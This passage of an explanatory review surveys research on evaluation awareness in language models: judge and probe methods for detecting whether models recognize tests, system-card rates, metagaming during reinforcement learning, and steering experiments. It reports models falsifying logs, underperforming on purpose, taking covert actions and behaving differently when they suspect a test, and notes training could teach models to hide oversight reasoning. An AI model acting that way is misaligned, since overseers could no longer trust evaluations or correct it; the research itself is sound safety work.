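Users of different models might also ask for different things. To check, the researchers kept only the first user message and the first reply. With the original replies, Opus 4.5's transcripts had the lowest average score, 0.569, while the other five models' averages ranged from 0.679 to 0.717. When each judge replaced the original reply with its own, the messages from Opus 4.5's users had the highest score of the six. Those messages looked slightly more like tests than other users' did, so Opus 4.5's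 low score must have come mainly from the style of its replies.

Replacing the last part of each conversation did not remove the effect. The researchers had the judge rewrite between one and nine of the final messages, and the original writer still accounted for 8.4 to 11.3 percent of the variation. They recommend using real conversations written by models from the judge's own family. For an unreleased model, which has no real users yet, they propose a statistical correction:

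1. Group the real transcripts by the family of the model that wrote them and by whether they are chats or agent tasks.
2. Adjust the scores in each group to have the same average and spread as the scores for the judge's own family.
3. Combine 90 percent of each original score with 10 percent of its adjusted score.

This raised AUROC by a further 0.03 to 0.07 for the six leading models and brought the results closer to those from own-family transcripts alone. The figures from 0.76 to 0.89 do not include this increase.

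Part of the gain may be an artifact of how AUROC treats ties. A model that answers five yes-or-no questions can give only six different scores, so many transcripts tie, and AUROC counts each tie between a test and a real conversation as half right. The correction changes only the scores of real conversations. If both transcripts score 1 and the correction lowers the real one to 0.98, the pair counts as fully right instead of half right, although the model's answers are the same. Almost all of the improvement in the correction's agreement with the own-family ranking of models also came within the first 5 percent of adjustment, as expected if breaking ties were responsible.

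### Probes and model size

Asking a model whether a conversation is a test may make it think of testing. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, avoided asking by training linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For one of the best probes, they took questions such as whether the model was aware it was being evaluated, and added the answer "yes" to one copy and "no" to another. The probe's direction was the difference between the average hidden states for the "yes" and "no" copies. They then scored 400 other prompts, labeled as tests or real use, by projecting each token's hidden state onto that direction and averaging the results.

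This probe had an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction at the same layer scored 0.517, prompt length scored 0.584, and the number of special characters scored 0.598. The researchers built probes from six kinds of training data at each of the model's 80 layers, 480 in all, and used the same 400 prompts to select the best layer for each kind. The random direction did not benefit from the same selection, so the comparison favors the trained probe.

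Nguyen and colleagues also applied the probe to prompts from tests of deception. It classified all the prompts about insider trading as tests, along with 94 percent of those about deliberate underperformance, 81 percent of role-playing prompts, and 37 percent of prompts from a collection called AI Liar. The researchers suggest that the AI Liar prompts may look more realistic because they are concise and describe situations similar to real ones.

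Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same approach to models of different sizes. They report a power law, in which multiplying a model's size by a fixed factor multiplies its score by another fixed factor. They count 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but identify only ten from those families: five Gemma, two Phi, two Llama and one GPT-OSS. They also tested several Qwen models but left them out of the main analysis. The Qwen scores did not rise with size, which the researchers attribute to possible exposure to test data during training.

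The score in this study was the largest distance from chance at any layer:

score = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

The score depends on how far a probe's AUROC is from 0.5, so 0.3 counts the same as 0.7, even though a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 usually ranks real prompts as more test-like than tests. The score also comes from the best layer, so even a meaningless probe will score above zero, because some layer's AUROC will differ from 0.5 by chance.

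Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, reanalyzed the results and found a correlation of 0.600 between size and score. Correcting for the choice of layer reduced it only slightly, to 0.561. Noël lacked the computing resources to run a stronger check on all the models, which involves rebuilding each probe with randomly swapped labels. This check had revealed serious problems in similar probe results by Archit Manek. For Qwen2.5-7B, Manek's published score was 0.190, while probes with swapped labels averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on how the software formatted the prompts.

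The apparent effect of model size also depends on the wording of the probe's training examples. Noël wrote six ways to introduce a task as a test and six ways to introduce it as real use, then trained a probe on each of the 36 combinations for each of four Qwen2.5 models. The tasks stayed the same. The correlation between model size and score was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15, and ranged from −0.988 to 0.939. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variation in scores. In two other model families, most combinations gave a positive correlation, but both families also had negative ones.

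The published disagreements fit this pattern. Manek found the opposite relationship with model size from Chaudhary and colleagues, and Noël could reproduce both directions by changing only the wording. Two files in the released data also appear to have their rows and columns swapped. This problem is unresolved, and the direction of a published trend depends on which layout is correct.

Larger models may still be better at recognizing tests. Scores in EvalDetectBench rise with model size and do not depend on a probe's wording, but the models also differ in training. The evidence is too weak to predict how well a future model will recognize tests based on its size.

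### The clues behind the scores

In Needham and colleagues' study, models explaining their answers often mentioned formatting, artificial web pages or "flags", which are hidden strings that a player has to find in a cybersecurity exercise. The strongest models also named particular benchmarks. Some models cited being asked about testing as evidence that they were being tested.

Models can also disagree about the same clue. One task in EvalDetectBench asks for a business spreadsheet and states that someone will grade the final message. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview treated the grading as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 judged the task practical because real work also involves review. GPT-5.4's answers also depended on how the question was worded. On two benchmarks of realistic work, one in software engineering and one in business tasks, it almost never said the motive was to measure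 the model's performance, but nearly always said the transcript came from a benchmark.

Devbunova separated a prompt's format from its purpose to test how much a probe depends on format. Devbunova trained one probe on the standard data, which consisted of benchmark questions and casual requests from real users, and a second on the same data plus casual prompts taken from a test and real requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. Both probes used hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

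| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual prompts from a test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual requests from real users | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognize benchmark formatting. Rewriting real requests in an academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect, so formal language was not the cause. Length was also an unlikely explanation, because prompts in the two training groups were of similar length.

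The second probe may have learned to recognize particular datasets, although Devbunova concludes that it learned to recognize the context of a test. All the casual test prompts were opening lines from one collection of dialogues, and the training and test examples came from the same sources. Neither probe classified any of 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench as a test, although researchers built both collections for testing. A probe that had learned a general concept of testing should have flagged at least some of them.

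The data used by Nguyen, Chaudhary and Noël have a similar weakness. The test prompts are mostly artificial multiple-choice questions, while the real-use prompts are requests from real users. Noël trained a classifier that only counted words, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choices" indicated a test, while "write" and "me" indicated real use. The classifier scored higher than the probes, but this does not make it a better detector, because it had learned from the labels of similar prompts and the probes had not. Its score does show that a probe could do well on these prompts by detecting only their wording.

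Heidari and colleagues compared successive versions of two Olmo models and found that probes could separate tests from real conversations even in the base versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The first stage of instruction training made the separation clearer, and later stages changed the probe's direction very little. The base models had presumably learned to represent differences between exam-like text and ordinary conversation, which doesn't require any notion that someone is testing the model.

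Relying on format can still be an effective way to recognize tests, because many real tests have a distinctive format. But a model's score on one kind of test may not predict how it will respond to another. A model that depends on multiple-choice formatting may miss a realistic simulation and mistake a student's homework for a benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues found the second kind of error when their probe classified real users' math questions as tests. Similarly, a model that has memorized a published benchmark may recognize it but do no better than chance at recognizing a new private one.

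### Asking as an upper bound

Li and colleagues treat models' performance when asked as an upper bound on how well they recognize tests unprompted. If a model cannot identify a test when asked, it probably will not do so while working on something else. The judge also reads the finished transcript, whereas a model in the middle of a task has seen only what has happened so far.

The bound holds only if the question does not distort the ranking of transcripts. Suppose a model would score two real conversations at 0.2 and 0.4 and two tests at 0.6 and 0.8. If mentioning tests adds 0.2 to every score, the AUROC stays at 1.0. But if it raises only the more ambiguous real conversation, from 0.4 to 0.7, that conversation outranks one of the tests and the AUROC falls to 0.75. The AUROC would then understate the model's ability. Choosing questions separately for each model improves results, which shows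 that poorly chosen questions also understate ability.

The measurement also depends on the model answering honestly. A model that recognized every test could hide this by always answering "real use", which would give an AUROC of 0.5. Random answers would also give about 0.5. Reversing its answers would not hide this, because an AUROC near 0 would show that the model could separate tests from real use. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither they nor earlier researchers tested whether models answer honestly.

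Dishonesty is a much greater concern when a score is low. A model cannot reach an AUROC of 0.89 on hundreds of transcripts by pretending to recognize tests, because it needs information that distinguishes them from real conversations. A model that scores near 0.5 may lack this information or may be concealing it. A probe of the model's hidden states might detect concealed information, but outside researchers cannot read those states in closed models such as Claude and GPT.

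## When models bring up testing unprompted

In March 2024, Alex Albert of Anthropic described an unexpected answer from Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic had hidden a sentence about pizza toppings in a long collection of documents about programming, startups and careers, then asked the model a question that only this sentence could answer. Opus answered correctly and added that someone might have inserted the sentence as a joke or to test whether the model was paying attention, because it fitted so badly with the rest.

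Opus brought up testing without being asked, whereas in the studies of how well models tell tests from real use, researchers showed models a transcript and asked. An unprompted remark shows that the model considered the possibility during the task itself. The lack of a remark shows much less, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. Opus raised the subject after noticing just one sentence that did not belong, and a test was only one of the two explanations it offered.

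### Stated rates in system cards

Developers now track such remarks in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks when they release it. By October 2025, the remarks had become common enough to spoil some tests. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests from its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. These tests put a model in extreme situations where it could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Like Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku gave many clear signs in all three scenarios that it recognized a test. The many variants of the tests were all based on these three scenarios, so Anthropic expected that Haiku also recognized the test in runs where it did not mention one.

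A few months later, an outside evaluator declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. According to Heidari and colleagues, statements that it was being tested appeared so often in the model's output that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. Good behavior on those tests would have been weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere, but the evaluator did not find that Opus 4.6 behaves badly.

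A model can mention testing more often without becoming more suspicious. In Anthropic's automated audits, where one model plays out many scenarios with another, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30 percent more comments about testing than Opus 4.6. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic attributed this mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. If a model often mentions testing when it refuses, more refusals will produce more mentions even if its reasoning about tests stays the same.

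In later cards, Anthropic reported significantly higher stated awareness of testing in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. It also described Claude Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading as significant, and added that the model did not always put either into words.

Anthropic released its newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Both voiced suspicion of testing more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this tendency makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

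The Mythos 5.2 card also reports a measure of evaluation awareness based on the model's internal states, which is easy to confuse with how often the model says it is being tested. An investigator with tools for reading those states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more requires a link between the internal signs of awareness and a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

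This measure can include transcripts in which the model never mentioned a test, and it leaves out those in which the model suspected one but did nothing about it. The 43 percent is therefore not the share of transcripts in which the model mentioned a test, or the share in which it suspected one. The blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card's wording leaves the overall prevalence unclear, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behavior.

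### Measurements by outside groups

Models from other developers also recognize tests. In June 2026, the Singapore-based lab Neo Research published evaluation-awareness scores for several leading Chinese models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) gives 60 percent for Kimi K2.6, 39 percent for GLM 5.1 and 17 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5, the American model in the comparison, had the highest score, at nearly 80 percent. The results therefore do not suggest that Chinese models are unusually prone to recognizing tests. The Chinese models' scores also vary widely, which makes it hard to generalize about them as a group.

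How often a model brings up testing depends on the scenario as well as the model. Kimi K2.5, an earlier model in the Kimi series, did so in about 7 percent of runs of a scenario about a funding email and about 25 percent of runs of a scenario that gave it an opportunity for serious misconduct. Because the rate can vary this much within one model, comparing two models means little unless both went through the same scenarios. Even then, a different mix of scenarios could change which model ranks higher.

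Some testers warn only in general terms that a model may have recognized its tests. The Beijing group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of a DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model in October 2026 and found it safer than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems on several of them. But the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, and Fangcun cautioned that the results may not fully reflect normal use. Without a rate for each evaluation, readers cannot tell which improvements to discount.

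### Recognition that stays unstated

Heidari and colleagues found a weak relationship between internal signals of testing and written remarks about it in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, a linear probe at the best layer distinguished real users' requests from prompts in MASK, an honesty test, with an AUROC above 0.7. The researchers then had each model answer 1,000 MASK prompts three times. A judge model rated each answer from 0 (no sign of test awareness) to 3 (strategically changing behavior because of that awareness).

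The share of answers rated above 0 ranged from 0.17 percent for Nemotron3-49B to 6.1 percent for Olmo3-32B. Most of these ratings were 1, for weak or ambiguous signs, and no model got a 2 or 3 on more than 0.2 percent of its answers. The judge was told to choose the lower rating when in doubt, so it may have undercounted vague hints, but it probably missed few plain statements.

The rarity of remarks is part of the reason that the probe's rank correlation with the judge's ratings never exceeded 0.19. If a share p of the answers gets a nonzero rating, even a probe that ranked all of those answers above all the others would have a correlation of only about:

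√(3p(1 − p))

Because the models rarely bring up testing unprompted, the probe's correlation with these remarks could be at most 0.41 for Olmo3-32B and 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B. A random direction in the same hidden states is limited equally, so it provides a fair comparison. For four of the six models, the probe's highest correlation was below the random direction's. The probe's largest advantage was in Qwen3-32B, at 0.188 compared with 0.134.

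However, all 1,000 prompts came from one test, MASK, so the comparison shows that the probe could not pick out which of that test's prompts would lead a model to mention testing. It does not show whether models mention testing more often on tests than in real conversations.

The gap also doesn't establish that the models recognized the test without mentioning it, because the probes may have responded to the format of the prompts, as Devbunova's standard probe did. Nemotron's last-token results fit this explanation. Its probe had an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers, which mostly reflect surface features, and fell to around chance after that. But when the researchers averaged the scores over all tokens, Nemotron's middle layers separated the prompts too.

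### The probability of a remark

A model's output probabilities offer a measure between probes and explicit statements. Instead of waiting for a model to mention a test, Aranguri, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, calculated how likely it was to do so. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a sentence the model might use to express suspicion, such as "The user might be testing".
2. Pause the model at the end of each sentence in its chain of thought, and add the chosen sentence there.
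3. Read the probability the model assigns to each token of the added sentence, and multiply these probabilities together.
4. Use the highest result from any point in the chain of thought as the prompt's score.

Suppose the five words are single tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.5, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.2. Their product is 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000. A sample of 100 answers would almost certainly not contain this sentence at that point, and the same would be true if the probability were a hundred times smaller. The calculation distinguishes the two cases without sampling any answers.

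Aranguri tested the method on Kimi K2.5, using safety-test prompts from Fortress and real requests from WildChat. The table compares the method's results with those of a judge model that read the chains of thought and counted how many expressed awareness of a test.

| Measure | Chains of thought sampled per prompt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "The user might be testing" | 0 | 0.74 |
| Probability of "The user might be testing" | 1 | 0.79 |
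| Probability of "This is clearly a test" | 0 | 0.83 |
| Share of chains of thought with a stated suspicion | 100 | 0.75 |

The scores with no samples are taken just before the model starts reasoning, which means much of the signal is already present once the model has read the prompt. However, Fortress prompts concern national security and public safety, and a model may be more likely to attribute any alarming request to testing. Aranguri's other task partly avoids this problem because it uses only Fortress prompts. The task was to predict which prompts would lead the model to state a suspicion at least once in 100 attempts, and the probability measured before any reasoning predicted this with an AUROC of 0.77.

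Whether the model states a suspicion in a particular run seems to be largely chance. Chains of thought with and without a stated suspicion had nearly the same scores, and whether a suspicion was stated explained only 0.4 percent of the variation. Whether the prompt led to a stated suspicion in any of 100 attempts explained 24.9 percent. Testers therefore can't assume that the model is unaware in runs where it states no suspicion. If a prompt leads to a stated suspicion 5 percent of the time, about 36 percent of 20-run samples will contain none.

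The method depends on the model having at least some tendency to express suspicion in words. A model that had learned never to mention tests might give a tiny probability to all sentences that express suspicion, even when it recognized a test. A probe would be more useful for that model, provided it measured more than the prompt's format.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, tested whether a model's awareness of being tested can affect its behavior without appearing in its text. The researchers surveyed open models in scenarios where an AI agent could commit serious misconduct, and found almost no stated awareness in most of them. They then fine-tuned a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, and split the steering direction for "test" into one part for recognizing the situation and another for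 choosing an action. Steering with a recognition direction made the model act more as it did in tests, without a proportional increase in remarks about testing.

Awareness of being tested can therefore change a model's behavior even when the model doesn't mention it, at least if researchers trained the model to react to tests. The experiment does not show how often this happens in models without such training. The researchers also found signs that stating the awareness reinforces the change in behavior.

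### How training raises it

A model can start talking about safety tests without being trained on them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. The stage was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no alignment tests. During this stage, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

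Schoen, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, see this as part of a broader pattern they call metagaming, which means reasoning about grading or monitoring that the scenario does not mention. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using outside knowledge to decide what a character does. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, in training or in real use. For example, it may reason about whether hidden checks will run on its code after submission. It can also be wrong about what the grader rewards.

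Reinforcement learning could encourage this habit because a model that works out what a hidden check measures may score higher than one that only follows the instructions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that enough of this training will tend to produce metagaming in any sufficiently capable model. They saw similar increases in more recent training runs, but they did not test the explanation by changing the rewards and training again.

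The researchers found evidence against a simpler explanation, that the model mentioned grading more only because it was writing more. In a scenario that gives the model an incentive to falsify safety logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The increase also depended on the consequences of the score. In both versions of another scenario, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased over training when a score above a threshold would block its release, but not when a score below the threshold would. Recognizing the evaluation therefore cannot by itself explain the difference.

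The training also changed the model's vocabulary, which makes its remarks about testing harder to count. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be observing or grading it. It used "Redwood", apparently from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, for nearly anything connected with safety or evaluation. The researchers needed extensive manual review to find these terms, and a search for words such as "test" would have missed many of the remarks.

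Later training, including safety training, had very different effects in different scenarios, as the table shows.

| Scenario | Metagaming late in capability training | Metagaming in the released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Underperforming on purpose to avoid restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |

The large drop for falsifying logs came with a fall in the rate of misconduct, from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or to stop writing about oversight while still taking it into account. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. They warn that training a model directly against reasoning about oversight could just teach it to hide that reasoning better.

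Models also refer to the evaluation during ordinary capability tests. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biology software company LatchBio, examined 2,544 runs by Kimi K3 and found that about 61 percent referred to the evaluation setup, compared with 28 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Kimi K3 sometimes mentioned a grader when there was none. LatchBio counted any mention of a grader or reference solution and any reasoning about how someone had created the task. This is much broader than counting only statements that a safety test is under way, so the 61 percent is not comparable with o3's 20.6 percent or with Neo Research's figures.

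### Tests, fiction and implausible tasks

A model that mentions being tested may be reacting to something else about the scenario, such as signs that it is fictional or that the task makes no sense. Claude 3 Opus noticed a misplaced sentence, which could have been a joke as easily as a test. If this is generally what happens, the rates at which models mention testing measure how strange the scenarios are as much as how well models recognize tests. A model could then miss a realistic test and voice the same suspicion about a real but bizarre event.

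Results from o3 partly support this reading. The rate at which o3 said it was in an alignment test rose to 20.6 percent on alignment tests but stayed at zero on difficult engineering tests, where the claim would have been false. But metagaming rose on both kinds of test, so o3 was learning to think about graders in general and mentioned alignment only in scenarios with a moral dilemma or a temptation to cheat.

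The workshop paper found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. For example, if managers at an invented company give an AI agent a job that no real company would, making the company's emails more realistic would not remove that clue. Awareness also disappeared, even in capable models, when the researchers removed instructions to reflect on their own thinking from the models' prompts. A high stated rate of awareness may therefore come partly from a prompt that encourages the model to question its situation.

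Aranguri's probabilities suggest that Kimi K2.5 distinguishes testing from fiction. Across the Fortress prompts, the probability of "The user might be testing" correlated at 0.59 with that of "This is clearly a test", but only at 0.08 with that of "This is a fictional scenario". However, in the workshop paper, only one of the four steering methods taken from Claude's system cards worked on the same model, and that method was based on the difference between fiction and reality. It also changed how harmful the model's behavior was, so it may have affected more than awareness of testing.

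These findings suggest that the remarks do not all reflect the same kind of recognition. A judge model that counts "this seems fictional" as awareness will produce a higher rate than one that requires a mention of testing, and the two rates may vary differently across prompts. Counting mentions of testing, fiction and grading separately would make the figures in system cards easier to interpret.

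Models sometimes bring up testing in real use too. OpenAI looked for metagaming, in which a model reasons about a grader or monitor. It found and manually confirmed this in about 0.01 percent of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent Codex, and in about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's replies in a sample of public traffic, or 300 in every million. The model did not show awareness that it was in real use in any of the confirmed cases.

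## Whether noticing a test changes behavior

Recognizing a test makes the results misleading only if the model behaves differently because of it. cheema points out that Anthropic, in the constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave, asks the model to act consistently whether or not it suspects a test. cheema calls this property evaluation invariance. A perfectly invariant model could recognize every test and still behave the same.

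Current models fall short of this, but findings differ by model and experiment. Awareness of a test made behavior safer in some cases, made it less safe in others, and sometimes barely changed it.

### Why comparing runs is not enough

The simplest approach is to compare the runs in which a model mentions a test with those in which it does not. But a model may mention testing mostly on alarming requests, which it would refuse more often anyway. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of alarming requests and 20 percent of mild ones, whether or not it suspects a test. It mentions testing in half of its answers to alarming requests and a tenth of its answers to mild ones. With 100 requests of each kind, the results are:

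| | Alarming requests | Mild requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions testing | 50 | 10 | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| Does not mention testing | 50 | 90 | 63 of 140 (45%) |

The runs that mention testing end in refusal much more often, although suspicion has no effect on this model.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found a similar gap in real data. The reasoning model QwQ-32B carried out 16.4 percent of harmful tasks when it showed awareness of being tested and 38.8 percent when it did not. The researchers suspect the tasks in the second group were simply less harmful. To find out whether awareness changes behavior, an experimenter has to alter the awareness and keep the request the same.

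### Steering toward and away from awareness

Abdelnabi and Salem steered three open reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, with a plausible website or organization in one version and an obviously invented one in the other. A judge model marked passages in each chain of thought that raised the possibility of a test, and passages that dealt only with the task. They trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of passage apart. To steer each model, they added or subtracted the probe's direction in the 800 rows of the model's weights most similar to that direction.

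The edits greatly changed what the models wrote. Without steering, 17.7 percent of QwQ's chains of thought on the held-out requests showed awareness of a test. Steering toward awareness raised the share to 57.9 percent, and steering away from it lowered the share to 0.8 percent.

To measure harmful behavior, the researchers gave the models 150 new pairs of tasks, such as forging a transcript from a real university and forging one from "Test University". A model complied by filling in a call to a document-making tool, so the researchers could check for a completed call without relying on a judge. The table shows how often each model complied.

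| Model and type of institution | Steered away from awareness | Not steered | Steered toward awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, real | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| QwQ, invented | 53.0% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3, real | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3, invented | 68.0% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen, real | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen, invented | 15.4% | 20.8% | 40.2% |

In QwQ and Distill-Qwen, harmful compliance rose and fell with test awareness. The usual worry is that models behave well because they know they are being tested, which would produce the opposite pattern. Only Qwen3 fit that worry, complying about twice as often when steered away from awareness. Abdelnabi and Salem infer that awareness of being tested had been reducing its compliance. But steering Qwen3 toward awareness also raised its compliance slightly, by about three of the 150 tasks with real institutions.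 Strong steering in either direction may have weakened its refusals for some other reason.

The first pattern makes sense if the models concluded that nothing real was at stake. Even without steering, all three models complied much more often when the institution was invented. Steering also made them more likely to describe the scenario as hypothetical, so it did not separate the belief that someone is judging them from the belief that their actions have no consequences, which might lead a model to comply where the first would lead it to refuse. The effect also depended on the kind of task. On requests from HarmBench, which mostly ask for text, a judge model found no significant change in compliance after steering.

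### Suppressing awareness in Claude

Steering experiments on Claude have more consistently linked awareness of a test to safer behavior. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to look for features that had grown during training. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, these included features for fake or suspicious content and for discussions of AI safety. Without steering, the model mentioned testing in about 80 percent of runs and never showed misaligned behavior. When Anthropic suppressed the features, the model mentioned testing in 0 to 40 percent of runs and showed misaligned behavior in 1 to 9 percent.

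The score of zero therefore depended partly on something the steering removed. The steered model still behaved well in at least 91 percent of runs. The scenarios were designed to provoke misconduct, so these figures do not predict how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use.

Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4.6 with several steering directions, and *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the results from the system card. Suppressing one direction, based on the difference between tests and conversations, moderately increased misaligned behavior and reduced mentions of testing. The steered model misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did without steering, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. The other awareness directions and random ones had much smaller effects on both measures.

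The random directions are a useful control because any large change to hidden states can damage a model's behavior. Their small effect suggests that misconduct increased because of what the suppressed direction represents, but that may not be awareness of a test. A direction that separates tests from conversations may also represent general suspicion or caution, and suppressing caution could cause misconduct by itself.

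### Training against covert actions

Test awareness also makes it harder to tell whether safety training has worked. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint study with Apollo Research on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. OpenAI warned that part of this improvement might come from the models getting better at recognizing tests.

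o3's stated awareness did rise after the training, from 2.3 to 4.5 percent, according to Longterm Wiki. That increase is too small to explain the improvement by itself. If the rates apply to the same tests, only 2.2 percent more runs mentioned a test, while covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points. But unstated awareness may have risen by more, and counting remarks cannot rule this out.

Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing a model's awareness of a test increases covert behavior and that injecting awareness reduces it. If so, training that raised awareness would lower the measured rate of covert actions even if it did not make the model more honest. The training may well have raised both awareness and honesty, so the fall to 0.4 percent is better treated as an upper limit on how much the model's honesty improved.

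### Adding and removing remarks about testing

Another way to test for an effect is to edit what the model writes. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) did this with eight open reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b. They used four sets of 500 questions, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions, and made three comparisons:

1. They ran each model ten times per question and compared the answers from runs with and without a spontaneous remark about testing.
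2. They inserted a remark about testing into chains of thought that had none, then let the model continue. As a control, they inserted a sentence in which the model reflected on its thinking but did not mention testing.
3. They cut off chains of thought just before the first remark about testing and had the model continue until it produced a version without one. As a control, they cut off the same chains just after the remark.

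Every comparison used answers to the same question, so differences between prompts could not produce a false effect like the one in the example above. The controls also account for the disruption caused by interrupting a chain of thought.

The effects were mostly very small. Spontaneous remarks were associated with a change of at most 3.7 percentage points in any category of answer, mainly on the safety questions. Inserting a remark a third of the way through the chain of thought had almost no effect on any of the four sets. Answers to the alignment questions, where a model could gain something by choosing a misaligned option, did not change noticeably in any of the experiments. Heidari and colleagues cite this study in arguing that the evidence on behavior is mixed.

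When the researchers inserted the remark at the very start, noncommittal answers to the political questions rose by 11.3 percentage points, but the same kind of remark a third of the way through had almost no effect. Knecht and colleagues infer that a model settles on an answer early and may mention testing only afterward. This agrees with Aranguri's finding that much of the signal is present before the reasoning begins.

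The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on safety. On the political questions, GPT-OSS-120b's share of left-leaning answers rose by 26.1 percentage points, while the other models that changed became more noncommittal, so the changes partly canceled out.

The experiment was likely to miss an effect for two reasons. The questions included no jailbreaks, so the models rarely gave unsafe answers to begin with, and awareness of a test could not make them much safer. Also, a model may still suspect a test after its remark about one is deleted. Most models needed several attempts to continue without mentioning a test, and many reached the limit of 20, which suggests that something in the prompt repeatedly made them suspect one.

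Researchers at Goodfire and AISI reached a different conclusion in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026). According to Feng, Minegishi and colleagues in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), the Goodfire and AISI researchers also manipulated the chain of thought, and found that refusals fell. Knecht and colleagues object that the causal results in the Goodfire and AISI paper come from a single model on a single test, Kimi K2.5 on Fortress. Fortress contains dangerous requests that a model might plausibly either refuse or answer, so behavior has more room to change than on questions that models nearly always answer safely. Both results could be correct for the prompts used.

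### What steering changes besides awareness

Steering usually changed behavior more than editing remarks did. This may be because steering also affects unstated awareness, which remains when a researcher deletes a sentence. Alternatively, steering may change behavior directly rather than through awareness.

Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first records whether the model takes the input for a test, and the higher the second is, the more likely the model is to refuse. A researcher finds that test prompts differ from ordinary ones by (2, 1) on average. The second entry differs because the test prompts were also more harmful. Subtracting (2, 1) from the hidden state (2, 3) gives (0, 2), which removes the test signal but also lowers the refusal entry by a third. The model will then refuse less often even if it never uses the first entry.

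Feng and colleagues looked for this problem in individual neurons, mainly in QwQ-32B. In each layer, a part of the network called the MLP block adds a vector to the hidden state. That vector is a sum over thousands of neurons:

o = Σⱼ aⱼ wⱼ

Here, aⱼ is neuron j's activation on the current token, and wⱼ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds in proportion to that activation. Because wⱼ is part of the model's weights, researchers can check whether it points toward refusal.

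The experiment had three steps:

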